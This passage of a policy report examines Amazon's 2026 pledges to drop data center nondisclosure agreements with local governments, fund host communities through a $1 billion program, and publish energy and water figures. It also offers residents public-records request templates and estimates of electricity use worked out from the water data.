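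Security is a good reason to withhold a floor plan or camera positions, but a poor reason to withhold a company's name or its expected water use.

Bourgeois claims more broadly that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen". West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, is a counterexample. A company is building a $10 billion data center there, although the parish president, Kenny Havard, chose not to use NDAs. Officials put the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the signed deal on the parish website. Residents still worry about noise, water and tax breaks, but they know what the tax breaks are. Havard accepts NDAs for proprietary information, but not for land sales or tax incentives.

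However, a county that insists on openness may lose a project, and whether that hurts the county depends on the project. Amazon dropped a plan for a data center in Frederick County, Maryland, after residents used the state's open meetings law to challenge two closed meetings with the company. A county official said that Amazon "seemed to underestimate the complexity" of the county's process, including its opportunities for public engagement, according to Boondoggle's *Piercing Amazon's Veil of Secrecy*. Amazon reportedly also disliked a county rule against certain zoning changes shortly before an election.

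Bourgeois also argues that NDAs let the agency bring more officials into the talks early on. This argument is stronger, because if Amazon can't bind officials to secrecy, it may tell fewer of them, tell them later, or put less in writing. A county could then know less than it did under an NDA.

### What the promise leaves out

"No longer use" could mean that Amazon signs no new NDAs, or that it has also stopped enforcing old ones, such as an agreement a county signed in 2024. Novaknown reported the day after the announcement that Amazon had not said whether it had released agencies from existing agreements. Until Amazon confirms a release in writing, a county should assume that its agreement still binds it. Amazon could settle the question for every county by publishing a general release.

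**Consultants.** In Wharton County, Texas, Amazon is preparing a 3,000-acre site for a $10 billion campus called Project Eagle. County officials signed an NDA with VisionFirst Advisors, a consultancy that had worked with Amazon before, according to CRE Daily's *Amazon’s $10B Houston Data Center Project Hits Snags*. An NDA with a consultant can silence the same officials, though it isn't an NDA between Amazon and a government agency. WIRED asked Amazon whether the new policy covers contractors who negotiate on its behalf, and Amazon didn't answer, according to Novaknown's account of the WIRED article.

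The Wharton County case also shows how secrecy makes ordinary facts hard to check. CRE Daily reports that the campus's peak demand will be up to 75 megawatts and that Amazon has not settled its total needs. That seems low for ten buildings and $10 billion, given that the first phase of Applied Digital's $3.6 billion campus will draw 300 megawatts. The figure may cover only part of the site, but residents can't easily find out from county officials who have signed an NDA.

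A developer that hopes to lease a building to Amazon can ask for an NDA in its own name. In Calvert County, Maryland, a commissioner signed one with Rowan Green Data in March 2025. The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat* reports that Amazon advertised a job there for a data center construction manager a year later. The ad doesn't prove that Amazon is Rowan's tenant, but residents couldn't tell whether it was, and the October promise wouldn't have helped them.

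The October promise is about "our projects", and it is similarly unclear whether Amazon would have counted Project Blue as one of them. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, said it was the only company behind the project. AWS denied having any "commitments or agreements in place to develop this project", according to Real Estate Daily News. That may be true despite the NDA, since an agreement to keep talks secret doesn't commit anyone to build.

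In Louisiana, officials sign the standard nondisclosure agreement with a state agency, not with Amazon. Amazon could therefore keep its promise while a mayor there still couldn't say that Amazon was coming. Amazon could fix this by telling the agency that it doesn't want officials to sign anything on its behalf.

**Utilities.** A city water department or a county sewer authority is part of government, so the promise should cover it. A power company owned by private shareholders is not, so Amazon can still sign confidential contracts with one, subject to the state utility regulator's disclosure requirements.

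State records laws generally let agencies withhold trade secrets even without an NDA. Garofalo writes that data center operators often refuse to reveal how much water a site will need because they consider the figure proprietary. Amazon hasn't promised to stop claiming trade secrets, and it may do so more often now that it can't use NDAs to keep documents confidential.

A confidentiality clause in a tax or land agreement would be a more obvious way around the promise, because Amazon would struggle to explain how it differs from an NDA.

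### What Microsoft, Google and Meta have promised

Microsoft made its pledge first, saying in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs "as a tool in its data center site selection and development" (quoted in Cooter (2026), *Hyperscalers allow more scrutiny of controversial data center plans*). Microsoft presented this as a decision to end NDAs with local governments, which on a natural reading includes existing agreements. A county with an old Microsoft NDA therefore has a better argument that the pledge covers it than a county with an old Amazon NDA. The wording also isn't limited to agreements with government agencies, so it might cover consultants. But the pledge is mainly about what Microsoft asks of local governments, and *Microsoft Drops NDAs for Ddata Center Projects* (Oladimeji, 2026) also describes it that way.

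Google followed in October. Later that month, Meta said only that it was reviewing its use of NDAs. WSB-TV reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google plan to "end or phase out" such agreements, but ending them differs from phasing them out, because a company that is phasing out its NDAs may keep some of them in force for years.

These changes came after months of public anger. At an event in April, the chairman of Arizona's utility commission called NDAs an important part of doing business but said that data centers sometimes "go overboard" with them, according to Bisnow. He thought more openness would relieve the political pressure.

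### The Raskin inquiry and the state bills

On 30 September, two days before Garman's essay, Representative Jamie Raskin opened an inquiry into how Amazon and three other companies use data center NDAs. Amazon may have been responding to him, though a policy change like this may take longer than two days to approve. Raskin was the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. Because his party was in the minority, he could ask for documents but couldn't issue a subpoena. If the companies reply and Raskin publishes their answers, they may show how many agreements are still in force.

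A state law would do more than Amazon's promise because Amazon couldn't withdraw it. The law could also cover developers and consultants, which would close several gaps in the promise. Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against data center NDAs, but by late August only Delaware's legislature had passed a transparency measure, according to *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026). Business groups opposed many of the bills.

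The Delaware measure is apparently *Senate Bill 312* (2026), which prohibits state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that keep information about large data centers from the public. WBOC reports that any such agreement would be "void and unenforceable". That wording seems useful against existing agreements too, although a company might argue that the state can't cancel a contract retroactively. The bill covers data centers that can use at least 100 megawatts. A Texas law with the same threshold wouldn't cover Project Eagle if the 75-megawatt figure is right.

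Other states have done less, or have gone the other way:

- In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro banned NDAs on data center projects in August for the agencies he oversees. The agreements that Spotlight PA found also included some with townships and counties, which the ban doesn't reach.
- Florida's new data center law doesn't ban NDAs with state agencies, and it lets companies keep their plans quiet for a year, according to Florida Phoenix's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis had wanted stricter rules.
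- Wisconsin's legislature considered four major data center bills in one session, including a ban on NDAs. None became law, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell.
- A Minnesota House committee passed a bill in March on whether an NDA can bind local staff, consultants and elected officials. Representatives of cities and counties had met with its sponsor to limit unintended effects, and the committee amended it, the League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* reports.

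In Pima County, the procurement director signed the NDA, so a ban that covered only elected officials would have missed it. For this reason, Noël recommends a broad definition of public employees. Noël also recommends fines for signing a prohibited NDA and would require officials to report the NDAs they have already signed, which would at least make old agreements public.

A county can restrict NDAs without waiting for its state legislature. The board of Big Rapids Township, Michigan, prohibits its officials and employees from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Pima County's rule is less strict. It allows secrecy at the start, but all NDAs expire 90 days before a vote so that residents have time to read the details. That would answer most of the reasonable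 arguments for secrecy, because a company can still buy its land quietly as long as it goes public before it needs the county's approval.

### What to ask for under public-records law

A resident doesn't need to know the company's name or the project's code name to make a useful request. It is better to ask about data centers in general, because a request for "Amazon" may miss agreements with a consultant or a shell company. For example:

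> Please send me every nondisclosure or confidentiality agreement in force at any time since 1 January 2023 that concerns a proposed or existing data center. Include agreements with developers, consultants and shell companies, agreements that individual officials or employees signed, and confidentiality clauses in other contracts. Please also send any letter that changes or ends such an agreement. If you withhold anything, please identify each document and cite the exemption that applies.

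The same request should go to the county, the city, the water utility and the state's economic development agency, since each may have signed its own agreement. Some counties leave business recruitment to a private nonprofit corporation, which may not have to answer the request. In that case, the county's contract with the corporation and the emails between them are the next records to request.

| Record | What it would show |
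|---|---|
| An NDA with Amazon dated after 2 October 2026 | Amazon has broken its promise |
| An NDA with Amazon from before that date, and no release | The county may still be under a duty of secrecy |
| A letter from Amazon releasing the county | Amazon applies the promise to old agreements, at least there |
| A recent NDA with a consultant or developer for an Amazon project | Amazon's promise doesn't end secrecy for projects like this one |
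| The county's notices to companies about records requests, and the replies | Whether Amazon still tries to block the release of documents |
| Project profiles and briefing memos | Possibly the company behind a code name |
| Officials' calendars and emails | Who knew about the project, and how long before the vote |
| Water agreements and capacity studies | The expected demand, or a redaction to challenge |
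| Agendas and minutes of closed meetings | Whether the board gave a lawful reason for closing the meeting |

The project profile is worth asking for by name. Arizona Luminaria reported that a one-page county document called "Project Profile: Project Blue" identified the company as AWS under the heading "Company Details".

If the county refuses to release a public record and cites only an NDA, its reason is usually weak, because the exemption has to come from the law. If it cites trade secrets, the resident can ask who made that claim and whether the company explained it in writing. A redaction of the annual water demand is much easier to challenge than one of a cooling design. If the county still refuses, a lawsuit may be the only way to get further, though a county board may vote before a judge rules. In Frederick County, the Sugarloaf Alliance, a local preservation group, won its public-records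 case over the county's dealings with Amazon, as Boondoggle's *REVEALED* recounts.

Some records are outside the county's control. A public registration with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation (2026) lists Amazon Data Services, Inc. as the owner of a building in Project Eagle. It also gives an address in Boling, a floor area of 189,060 square feet and an estimated cost of $300 million. Despite the NDA in Wharton County, anyone who checked the state register after 5 August 2026 could see who owned the building. In Arizona, Beale and the local power company filed an agreement with the state utility commission for 286 megawatts by May 2028. Building registers and utility filings like these are worth searching before a resident spends weeks arguing with the county.

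An answer of "no records" does not prove that Amazon is keeping its promise, because Amazon may have no project in the county or a consultant may have had another body sign the NDA. One new NDA between Amazon and a county would disprove Garman's sentence, but confirming it would require records from more than one county. In late 2027, researchers could follow the Virginia study's model by sending the same request to every locality with an Amazon project, sorting the agreements by date and signer, and checking whether any with Amazon are dated after 2 October 2026. They should count agreements with consultants and developers separately, because a fall in Amazon's own NDAs would mean little if those agreements had risen by the same number.

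## The $1 billion for host communities

Built Together is the only part of the October announcement with a dollar total. It comes to more than $1 billion over five years, or a little over $200 million a year. According to ABC News, Amazon had already spent more than $1 billion over the previous three years in the communities where it has many data centers, or about $333 million a year. If Built Together replaced all of that spending, those communities would get about 40% less a year than before.

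### What the money is for

The promise that could reach the most people is to pay what community college students still owe after financial aid for certain certificates and associate degrees in fields such as IT, fiber optics, and heating and cooling. Amazon also plans to open 16 more training centers for the skilled trades. Osmonbekov reports that the centers are meant to prepare people for jobs with Amazon and its construction partners.

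Amazon will also pay for energy-efficiency upgrades, water projects and flexible local funds. The flexible funds can go to affordable housing, food assistance, roads, parks and fire equipment.

| Purpose | Amazon's target | Amount itemized |
|---|---|---|
| Community college | More than 300,000 students could gain access over five years | About $100 million, for endowments |
| Skilled-trades training | 16 more centers, up to 100,000 trainees a year by the end of 2028 | About $100 million |
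| Energy efficiency | More than 30,000 homes and 300 schools and community buildings | None |
| Water projects | None | None |
| Local priorities | Funding every year | None |

That leaves about $800 million without a breakdown. One is hard to estimate from the targets, because the cost of meeting them could vary widely. The federal weatherization program, which insulates and repairs the homes of low-income families, spends very roughly $8,000 per home. At that price, 30,000 homes would cost $240 million. If Amazon instead gave each household light bulbs and a thermostat worth $200 in total, it would spend $6 million and could report the same number of homes.

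### What a $100 million endowment can pay for

An endowment is money that a college or its foundation invests permanently, spending only part of the return each year so the fund keeps its value. American colleges typically spend 4% to 5% of an endowment a year, so $100 million would provide a total of $4 million to $5 million a year for the colleges that share it.

That is very little for 300,000 students. Spread evenly over five years, they would number 60,000 a year, and $5 million would come to about $83 for each of them. How many students the money could really support depends on what each one still owes after aid (the first two costs here are only illustrative):

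| What the money covers | Cost per student per year | Students supported by $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Boots, books or an exam fee, if grants already cover tuition | $500 | 10,000 |
| Tuition, fees and books, if the student gets no grants | $5,000 | 1,000 |
| Everything that aid leaves unpaid | $16,000 | About 310 |

The $16,000 figure comes from *Even with aid, community college now costs $16K a year* (Lake, 2026). Tuition and fees average only about $4,000, so the larger figure presumably includes rent and food. Amazon's program in Virginia covers tuition, fees, books, exams and required equipment, but Amazon doesn't list rent or food among the covered costs.

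So either much of the unitemized $800 million will also go to college costs, or most of the 300,000 are people who could use the program but won't. When people repeat a count of those who can apply, they tend to overstate what it means.

The EDU Ledger's *Amazon’s Free-College Pledge Comes Amid Data Center Backlash* (2026) describes a plan to "connect more than 300,000 residents with no-cost degrees and credentials". Readers could easily take this to mean 300,000 graduates, but fewer than half of US community college students finish a credential within six years.

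Low-income students may also gain less from free tuition than it seems, because a federal Pell Grant, worth up to about $7,400 a year, already covers tuition at most community colleges. A program that pays only the remaining tuition therefore spends most of that money on students from better-off families. Virginia's state program, G3, has also helped low- and middle-income students with tuition, fees and books since 2021 in many of the fields that Amazon now supports. Amazon's money there probably matters most for families above G3's income limit and for costs such as exams and work boots.

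An endowment has the advantage over yearly grants that it would still pay out in 2040, long after the pledge has ended. But Amazon could count the full $100 million as soon as it transferred the money, while students would have received at most about $25 million after five years.

Walla Walla Community College in Washington State received $15 million from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, which is 15% of the amount Amazon has itemized for endowments nationwide. Lake reports that the gift came without conditions and that the college is using it to cover what financial aid doesn't.

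### How much training is 100,000 trainees?

Dividing $100 million among 16 training centers gives about $6 million each. That might pay for a building and equipment, but probably not for many years of teaching as well.

If the new centers trained all 100,000 people, each would take more than 6,000 a year. If courses lasted four weeks, like the paid pre-apprenticeship program Amazon already had, each center would have to teach about 480 people at a time. Existing centers could take some of the trainees, and workshops lasting a day or two would need far less room. Amazon's target is "up to" 100,000, so it could train many fewer people without breaking its promise.

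The number of trainees is a poor measure of what a county gets. Better measures are the hours of training per person and the share of trainees who have a job in the field six months later.

### Would Amazon have spent the money anyway?

TechSpot's *Amazon is spending $1 billion to win over towns* (2026) describes the $1 billion as coming on top of Amazon's existing efforts. That suggests the money is additional, meaning Amazon would not have spent it without the pledge, but Amazon could still let the existing efforts shrink.

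| What happens to existing giving | Existing giving per year | Built Together per year | Total per year | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It continues unchanged | $333 million | $200 million | $533 million | $2.67 billion |
| It falls by $200 million a year | $133 million | $200 million | $333 million | $1.67 billion |
| Built Together replaces it | $0 | $200 million | $200 million | $1 billion |

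In the middle case, Amazon spends the full $1 billion and host communities as a group are no better off.

The $333 million baseline is uncertain, because a company can count many things as spending in a community. Osmonbekov reports, for instance, that Meta says it has put more than $550 million into water and sewer systems in the places that host its data centers. Residents may benefit from a new water main, but a data center may also need it to operate. If Amazon's past $1 billion includes a lot of infrastructure like this, its gifts were smaller than $333 million a year.

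Amazon's giving would probably also have grown without the pledge, because the company is building in more places. The $333 million was about 0.26% of Amazon's capital spending in 2025. The same share of this year's expected capital spending would be about $570 million, more than the total in the best case above.

Amazon's other pledges make double counting easy. AWS (2026) describes a separate $2.5 billion commitment to education and skills, called Future Ready 2030. Amazon might count a new training center toward both pledges. Amazon also reported in August that it had more than 50 water projects on track to return 5.8 billion gallons a year to communities, as part of its goal of being water positive by 2030. If Built Together pays for some of those projects, that money may be spending Amazon had already planned.

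A payment is probably additional if Amazon hadn't promised it before 2 October 2026, no permit, contract or other pledge required it, and Amazon didn't need it for its own operations. A county should also check the total it receives from Amazon, since Amazon could make a new payment and stop an old one. Suppose Amazon gave a county's schools and charities $250,000 a year before the pledge. If it gives $300,000 through Built Together in 2027 and ends the earlier grants, the county gains $50,000 that year.

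### Which counties qualify, and who decides

ABC News reports that the money is for communities where Amazon operates data centers, and Capelouto says it is for "data center counties". Neither description makes clear whether a county qualifies if Amazon only leases space there, or if the county gets construction traffic from a data center just across its border.

Amazon seems willing to support communities before it finishes a data center there. In Somervell County, Texas, where it is still planning a campus next to a nuclear power plant, Amazon says Built Together will support education and job training. It also plans to launch a community fund there soon.

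In Virginia, the college program is available at eight of the state's 23 community colleges, and all eight serve communities where Amazon operates data centers. Community colleges usually serve several counties, so some students from counties without an Amazon data center may benefit too.

How much each county gets depends on how many are eligible. If 50 counties shared $200 million a year equally, each would get $4 million, and if 100 did, each would get $2 million. Amazon will presumably not divide the money equally, and a place with dozens of data centers, such as Northern Virginia, may get much more than a rural county with one.

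Garman wrote that "this is not Amazon deciding what communities need" and that Amazon would work with county officials and "trusted community organizations" to identify the best investments. But Amazon will presumably choose those organizations, and it may be able to turn down a project. It has also already decided to put large sums into college and trades training, so a county that would rather have a new ambulance can apparently ask for one only from the flexible part of the money.

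Amazon's existing community funds are small. In Richmond County, North Carolina, it committed $150,000 for grants of up to $10,000. In July 2026, it opened a $150,000 fund in Frederick County, Maryland, to applications from individuals, schools, nonprofits and other groups. Ten weeks later, it announced $163,000 in grants to 17 organizations there, slightly more than it had promised.

The average grant in Frederick County was less than $10,000, though, and a new fire engine can cost around $1 million. If Built Together is to pay for roads and fire equipment, its local funds will have to be much larger than these.

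The money also creates a conflict of interest. Officials who help choose projects may later have to vote on Amazon's next rezoning, and may find it harder to vote no if a new park depends on Amazon's goodwill. A county could reduce this conflict by having a separate committee choose the projects and by settling the yearly amounts before any application reaches the board.

### What Amazon promises to report

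Osmonbekov quotes Garman as promising "transparent reporting on outcomes" for the yearly local funding. It is less clear whether the promise also covers the colleges, training centers and home upgrades.

Much of what companies report is activity, such as the number of homes upgraded. An outcome is a change in someone's life or bills, such as a fall in those homes' electricity use. For the college program, the outcome would be the number of students who earned a credential and wouldn't have done so without the money. That is hard to measure, but Amazon could start by reporting how many students received a payment and the average amount.

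An Amazon grant in Louisa County, Virginia, shows how the choice of measure matters. The grant paid for rooftop solar panels at the Louisa County Resource Council, a charity that runs more than a dozen freezers and refrigerators. The panels should cut its utility bill by about $1,000 a month. The charity estimates that the savings could provide nearly 48,000 meals a year. That is 25 cents a meal, so the estimate presumably assumes a lot of donated food. Anyone with the old and new bills can check the saving, but the number of meals depends on the charity's assumptions.

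### Is it "a drop in the bucket"?

Stand.earth, an environmental group, called Amazon's pledge "a drop in the bucket", which is fair relative to the company's finances. The $200 million a year is about 0.1% of Amazon's expected capital spending for 2026, and roughly equal to one day of AWS's operating income in the third quarter.

But the same money can be large for a small county. Before the October announcement, Amazon had promised more than $7 million in community contributions in Montgomery County, Missouri, including money for emergency dispatch services and a gathering space at the fairgrounds. That is more than $600 for each of the county's roughly 11,000 residents. The $150,000 community fund, taken alone, is about $13 per resident.

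A more serious objection is that grants don't address the harm people are worried about. When Microsoft made similar promises in January, Stand.earth (2026) wrote that the plan read as a sales pitch asking communities to "just trust us". It said the plan didn't address the "buyer's remorse" of places already paying for data centers, and criticized Microsoft for not mentioning renewable energy. Doubling Amazon's fund wouldn't answer this kind of objection, because scholarships don't reduce generator noise.

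Amazon argues that the grants are only one part of what it offers. The Data Center Commitment deals separately with electricity costs and noise, Amazon also pays local taxes, and Garman says communities will choose how to use the local funds. That argument is reasonable as long as Amazon keeps its other promises. It also means that a county shouldn't drop a noise limit or a water condition in return for a grant.

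### What Amazon had paid or launched by early December

The clearest result so far is in Virginia, where by mid-November Amazon had announced "tens of millions of dollars" for the Virginia Foundation for Community College Education. The money supports students in healthcare, education and public safety, as well as in the technical fields Amazon recruits from. Students first use all the federal and state aid they qualify for, and the program pays the rest.

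Amazon's announcement of the Virginia gift gives neither an exact sum nor a payment schedule. Amazon wrote that it was "providing" the money, while Henrico Citizen described it as a pledge in its headline, *Amazon pledges millions to cover in-demand career training at Virginia community colleges*. If Amazon spent the $1 billion evenly, it would spend about $33 million in the first two months. The Virginia gift alone might be enough to keep that pace if Amazon has already paid it rather than only pledged it.

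The gift agreement would settle this. Virginia's community college system is a state agency, so a resident can request its copy. The foundation's annual tax return should also show its total contributions, but the public version may leave out donors' names.

Loudoun County, Virginia, got a larger known sum by bargaining. In October, Amazon agreed to withdraw its plan for four data centers on the former university campus in Ashburn, according to Potomac Local News' *Amazon drops data center plan for GW campus in Ashburn* (2026). Amazon will give the county $5 million for housing and 25 acres, worth about $65 million, for an arts center and an indoor sports facility. It also gave up any legal action to build data centers on the campus. The county will speed up its review of Amazon's plan for housing and other development on the rest of the land.

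If Amazon counted the land and the housing money toward Built Together, this one deal would make up 7% of the $1 billion. But Loudoun got both through a land-use deal, and would probably have asked for something similar without the pledge.

Applying the test for additional spending to several of Amazon's payments and promises gives mixed results:

| Payment or promise | Is it likely to be additional? |
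|---|---|
| Tens of millions for Virginia's community colleges | Probably, at least in part. Amazon announced it under Built Together, but had worked with the colleges for years |
| Land and $5 million for housing in Loudoun County | Probably not, because Amazon offered them in a land-use deal |
| $150,000 in grants to 16 groups in Montgomery County, Missouri, on 29 October | No, because Amazon had already promised the fund |
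| $3.75 million for a water project near the planned Texas campus | Doubtful, because such projects also serve Amazon's 2030 water goal |
| $2.5 million for energy assistance and efficiency in Indiana | Doubtful, because Amazon lists it with its utility agreement there |

Amazon may not have counted all the items in the table toward the $1 billion, so a list of what it does count would be useful.

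Amazon has shown no sign yet of cutting its older programs. In November it opened two more Think Big Spaces (science and technology classrooms) in Fayette County, Ohio, bringing the state's total to 26. But two months is too short to judge, and a cut might not show until Amazon sets its local budgets for 2027 or 2028.

### What a county should ask before it counts on the money

A county official could send Amazon these questions in a letter and publish the answers:

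1. How much will this county receive in each year through 2031? Without a yearly schedule, Amazon could leave most of the spending until the end.
2. Does any of the money depend on a vote, a permit or the opening of a data center? The county should know what happens to the money if it passes a moratorium.
3. What has Amazon given to recipients in this county in each year since 2023, and which of those payments will continue? This is the baseline for judging whether the new money is additional.
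4. Will any payment also count toward Future Ready 2030, the water goal, or something Amazon already owes under a permit or utility agreement?
5. How much will arrive as cash? If Amazon gives land, equipment or staff time, the county should ask who decides what it is worth.
6. Who makes the final choice of local projects, and can Amazon reject one that the county has chosen?
7. Will the college money be an endowment or yearly grants, and which costs will it cover? The local college can say how many of its students still owe money after aid, and how much.
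8. Who will pay for upkeep? A new park needs mowing after 2031, and a new fire engine needs a crew.
9. Will the yearly report list every recipient and amount in the county? With a list like that, a reporter could call the recipients and check.
10. Will Amazon put its answers in a signed agreement? If it won't, the county should leave the money out of its budget until it arrives.

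## Annual reports on energy and water use

Amazon has promised to publish its energy use, water use and share of carbon-free power every year, according to Inside the Suits. On water, Amazon is mostly promising to repeat what it did in June 2026, when it disclosed a worldwide total for the first time. The electricity total for its data centers will be new, because Amazon's 2025 reports don't contain one.

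Kara Hurst, Amazon's sustainability chief, invited people to "hold us accountable" in the September interview with Angelo. To do that for figures like these, people outside Amazon must be able to find errors in them. Amazon has already published enough information for a few such checks.

### What Amazon already publishes

Most of the worldwide figures are in Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025 AWS Summary*, which came out in July 2026.

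| Figure | Latest value, for 2025 | What the October promise adds |
|---|---|---|
| Water withdrawn | 2.5 billion gallons (9.4 billion liters) | A new total every year |
| Water efficiency | 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, with yearly values back to 2021 | Little |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | 1.14 | Little |
| Electricity used | None | A first total |
| Share of carbon-free energy | None, though Amazon wrote in July that it would report one "in the future" | A schedule |

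Amazon also publishes some local water figures. AWS's *Virginia Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 996,204,576 liters (263 million gallons) for Northern Virginia in 2025, and its *Indiana Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) gives 91,720,448 liters (24 million gallons) for Indiana. Such exact totals suggest that AWS adds up meter readings, so it presumably has a figure for each site.

It is less clear whether Amazon will publish local figures. Inside the Suits lists the promise but mentions no breakdown by state or site, so a county should expect worldwide totals, and perhaps more state fact sheets, unless Amazon confirms otherwise. Only Google and Meta report water withdrawals for every municipality where they operate, according to Latitude Media, and they do so only once a data center is running.

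A state total can be nearly as useful as a site figure if the company has one big campus in the state. But a resident of any one county in Northern Virginia can learn very little from the state total, because Amazon has many data centers in several counties there.

### What the measures mean

Water withdrawal is all the water a data center takes from a source. Water consumption is the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. If a data center takes 10 million gallons and 3 million return to the same river through a sewage plant, it has withdrawn 10 million and consumed 7 million. Amazon's total is for withdrawals.

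The other measures are ratios:

- **PUE** = total electricity ÷ electricity used by the computers
- **Water efficiency** = liters withdrawn ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computers
- **Progress toward water positive** = (reused water + replenished water) ÷ (water withdrawn − water from sustainable sources) × 100%

A PUE of 1.14 means that for every 100 kilowatt-hours the computers use, the building uses another 14 for cooling, lighting and other overhead. PUE doesn't show how much electricity a data center uses in total, since a building could double in size and keep the same PUE. Similarly, the water efficiency metric, which Trellis says the trade group Green Grid developed about 15 years ago, doesn't show total water use.

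The two ratios also affect each other. Amazon cools most of its data centers with outside air, and on hot days it evaporates water to cool that air first. It could use less water by running more refrigeration, but that would take more electricity, often on summer afternoons when the grid is under the most strain. If a county demands zero water use, the data center may therefore need a larger power connection.

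Amazon aims to be "water positive" by 2030, meaning that it would return more water to communities than its data centers use. Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026) describes the goal in terms of consumption. Amazon's formula starts from withdrawals, a stricter measure, but then subtracts water from sustainable sources, such as reclaimed wastewater.

Amazon reports that it was 75% of the way to its goal at the end of 2025. Its data centers used 849 million liters of reclaimed water that year, which leaves about 8.55 billion liters to replenish. Three quarters of that is 6.4 billion liters, or about two thirds of all the water withdrawn, which matches the share Latitude Media reports. But Amazon also writes that its replenishment projects returned 9.4 billion liters in 2025, which would put it at about 110%. Perhaps some projects count only toward other goals,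 such as a separate one for India that includes warehouses and offices. Amazon could explain the difference by publishing the volume it counts for data centers.

Because the goal is worldwide, a surplus in one place can also hide a deficit in another. Amazon expects its pipe repair projects in three Mexican urban areas to return at least 2.5 billion liters of water a year. That is two and a half times what AWS withdrew in Northern Virginia, but none of it replenishes Virginia's water supply.

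### Efficiency or totals?

Brandon Oyer, who heads energy and water for AWS in the Americas, told Latitude Media that efficiency is the best metric and that total volumes are "just big numbers". Efficiency is better than total volume for comparing cooling designs, and Amazon's has improved greatly. At its 2022 rate of 0.19 liters per kilowatt-hour, Amazon would have used about 3.9 billion gallons of water for the same computing in 2025, instead of 2.5 billion.

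The demand on a town's wells depends on the total water a data center withdraws, however efficiently it uses that water. Quartz (2026) reports that withdrawals at the sites Amazon owns and operates fell 2% from 2024 to 2025, while liters per kilowatt-hour fell 20%. If the efficiency figures apply to those sites, their computers used roughly 22% more electricity (0.98 ÷ 0.80). If electricity use keeps growing at that rate, Amazon will have to cut liters per kilowatt-hour by about 18% every year to keep its water use flat.

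A leaked Amazon memo from 2022 projected that the company's data centers would use 7.7 billion gallons of water a year by 2030, according to APH Networks' *Amazon*, a repost of a PCMag article. Water use would have to grow by about 25% a year to reach that level from 2.5 billion gallons. Amazon has become more efficient since the memo, so the projection may well be out of date, but only yearly totals would show whether it is.

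The 2% fall also leaves out a lot. *Amazon Data Centers Consumed 2.5 Billion Gallons of Water in 2025* (Oladimeji, 2026) notes that Amazon didn't disclose water use at leased sites separately. AWS leases about as much data center and office space as it owns. If it leased more buildings next year and built fewer, withdrawals at its own sites could fall while total withdrawals rose.

Comparisons with other companies need similar care. Amazon says it is seven times as water-efficient as the industry average of 0.84 liters per kilowatt-hour. Hale (2026), in *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year*, reports that Amazon also compared itself with Google, whose figure was 1.15. Oladimeji notes that this compares all of Amazon's facilities with Google's AI-focused ones. Microsoft's figure, 0.27 according to Trellis, is much closer to Amazon's.

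### How much electricity do the water figures imply?

Amazon hasn't published its data centers' electricity use, but anyone can estimate it by running the efficiency formula backwards:

1. 9.4 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour = about 78 billion kilowatt-hours, or 78 terawatt-hours (TWh), for the computers.
2. 78 TWh × a PUE of 1.14 = about 89 TWh for the whole buildings.

Because Amazon rounds its figures, the true result could be between about 85 and 94 TWh. The midpoint equals about 2% of US electricity use, although some of Amazon's data centers are outside the US. It corresponds to an average draw of about 10 gigawatts.

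There is no official total to compare this with. Amazon's *2025 Sustainability Reporting Framework Summary* is an index that matches the company's disclosures to common reporting standards. Its entry for energy consumption refers readers to the climate section and data tables of Amazon's *Sustainability Report 2025*, which contain no electricity total.

Outside estimates suggest that the result of 89 TWh is about the right size. S&P Global (2026) puts the computing capacity of the data centers Amazon built itself at more than 7.2 gigawatts in early 2026. Even at full capacity all year, 7.2 gigawatts would use only 63 TWh, so leased buildings would have to account for much of the rest. Cleanview's *Amazon's Power Playbook* (2026), a commercial research report, counts 13.9 gigawatts in operation, which is more than enough to use 89 TWh in a year.

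The main weakness of this estimate is that the two water figures may not cover the same buildings. The 9.4 billion liters include water used at leased and shared data centers, but the Virginia fact sheet gives water efficiency only for data centers AWS operates. If the worldwide figure of 0.12 also covers only those, the estimate overstates the electricity they use.

This estimate will be a useful check on the first total Amazon publishes. A figure for 2025 well outside 85 to 94 TWh would mean that Amazon had described at least one of its numbers badly. A figure for 2026 should be higher, around 110 TWh if growth continued at 22%. Amazon could also publish a single total for the whole company, including warehouses and offices. That might satisfy the words "energy use" but wouldn't show how much the data centers use.

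The same method, applied to Northern Virginia's efficiency figure of 0.06, gives about 17 TWh for the computers and 19 TWh for the buildings. The region therefore appears to do about a fifth of Amazon's computing with a tenth of its water, so Amazon's other data centers must use more water per kilowatt-hour than the worldwide average. Northern Virginia's figure halved from 0.12 in one year, and AWS doesn't explain why in the fact sheet. A county official there could ask whether the cause was the weather, new equipment or a change in what AWS counts.

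The method does not work for Indiana. AWS gives only a design value of 0.01 liters per kilowatt-hour, which is what its engineers expect rather than a measurement. Because the value is rounded, it could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, which would put the computers' electricity use anywhere from 6 to 18 TWh. The table in the Indiana fact sheet is also labeled "Georgia".

AWS also claims in its Georgia fact sheet that its worldwide water efficiency improved 33% from 2024 and 60% since 2021. The annual report gives 20% and 52%, which fit the yearly values. The 33% figure would be correct if measured from 2023. Errors like these may be harmless, but an outside auditor for the water figures would probably have caught some of them. The assurance statements in Amazon's report cover carbon and renewable energy, not water.

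### How many data centers share the average?

Garman wrote that Amazon's average data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, the equivalent of 42 US households, and that a typical data center in the industry uses about 170,000. At that average, Amazon's worldwide total of about 6.8 million gallons a day would mean it has at least 520 data centers.

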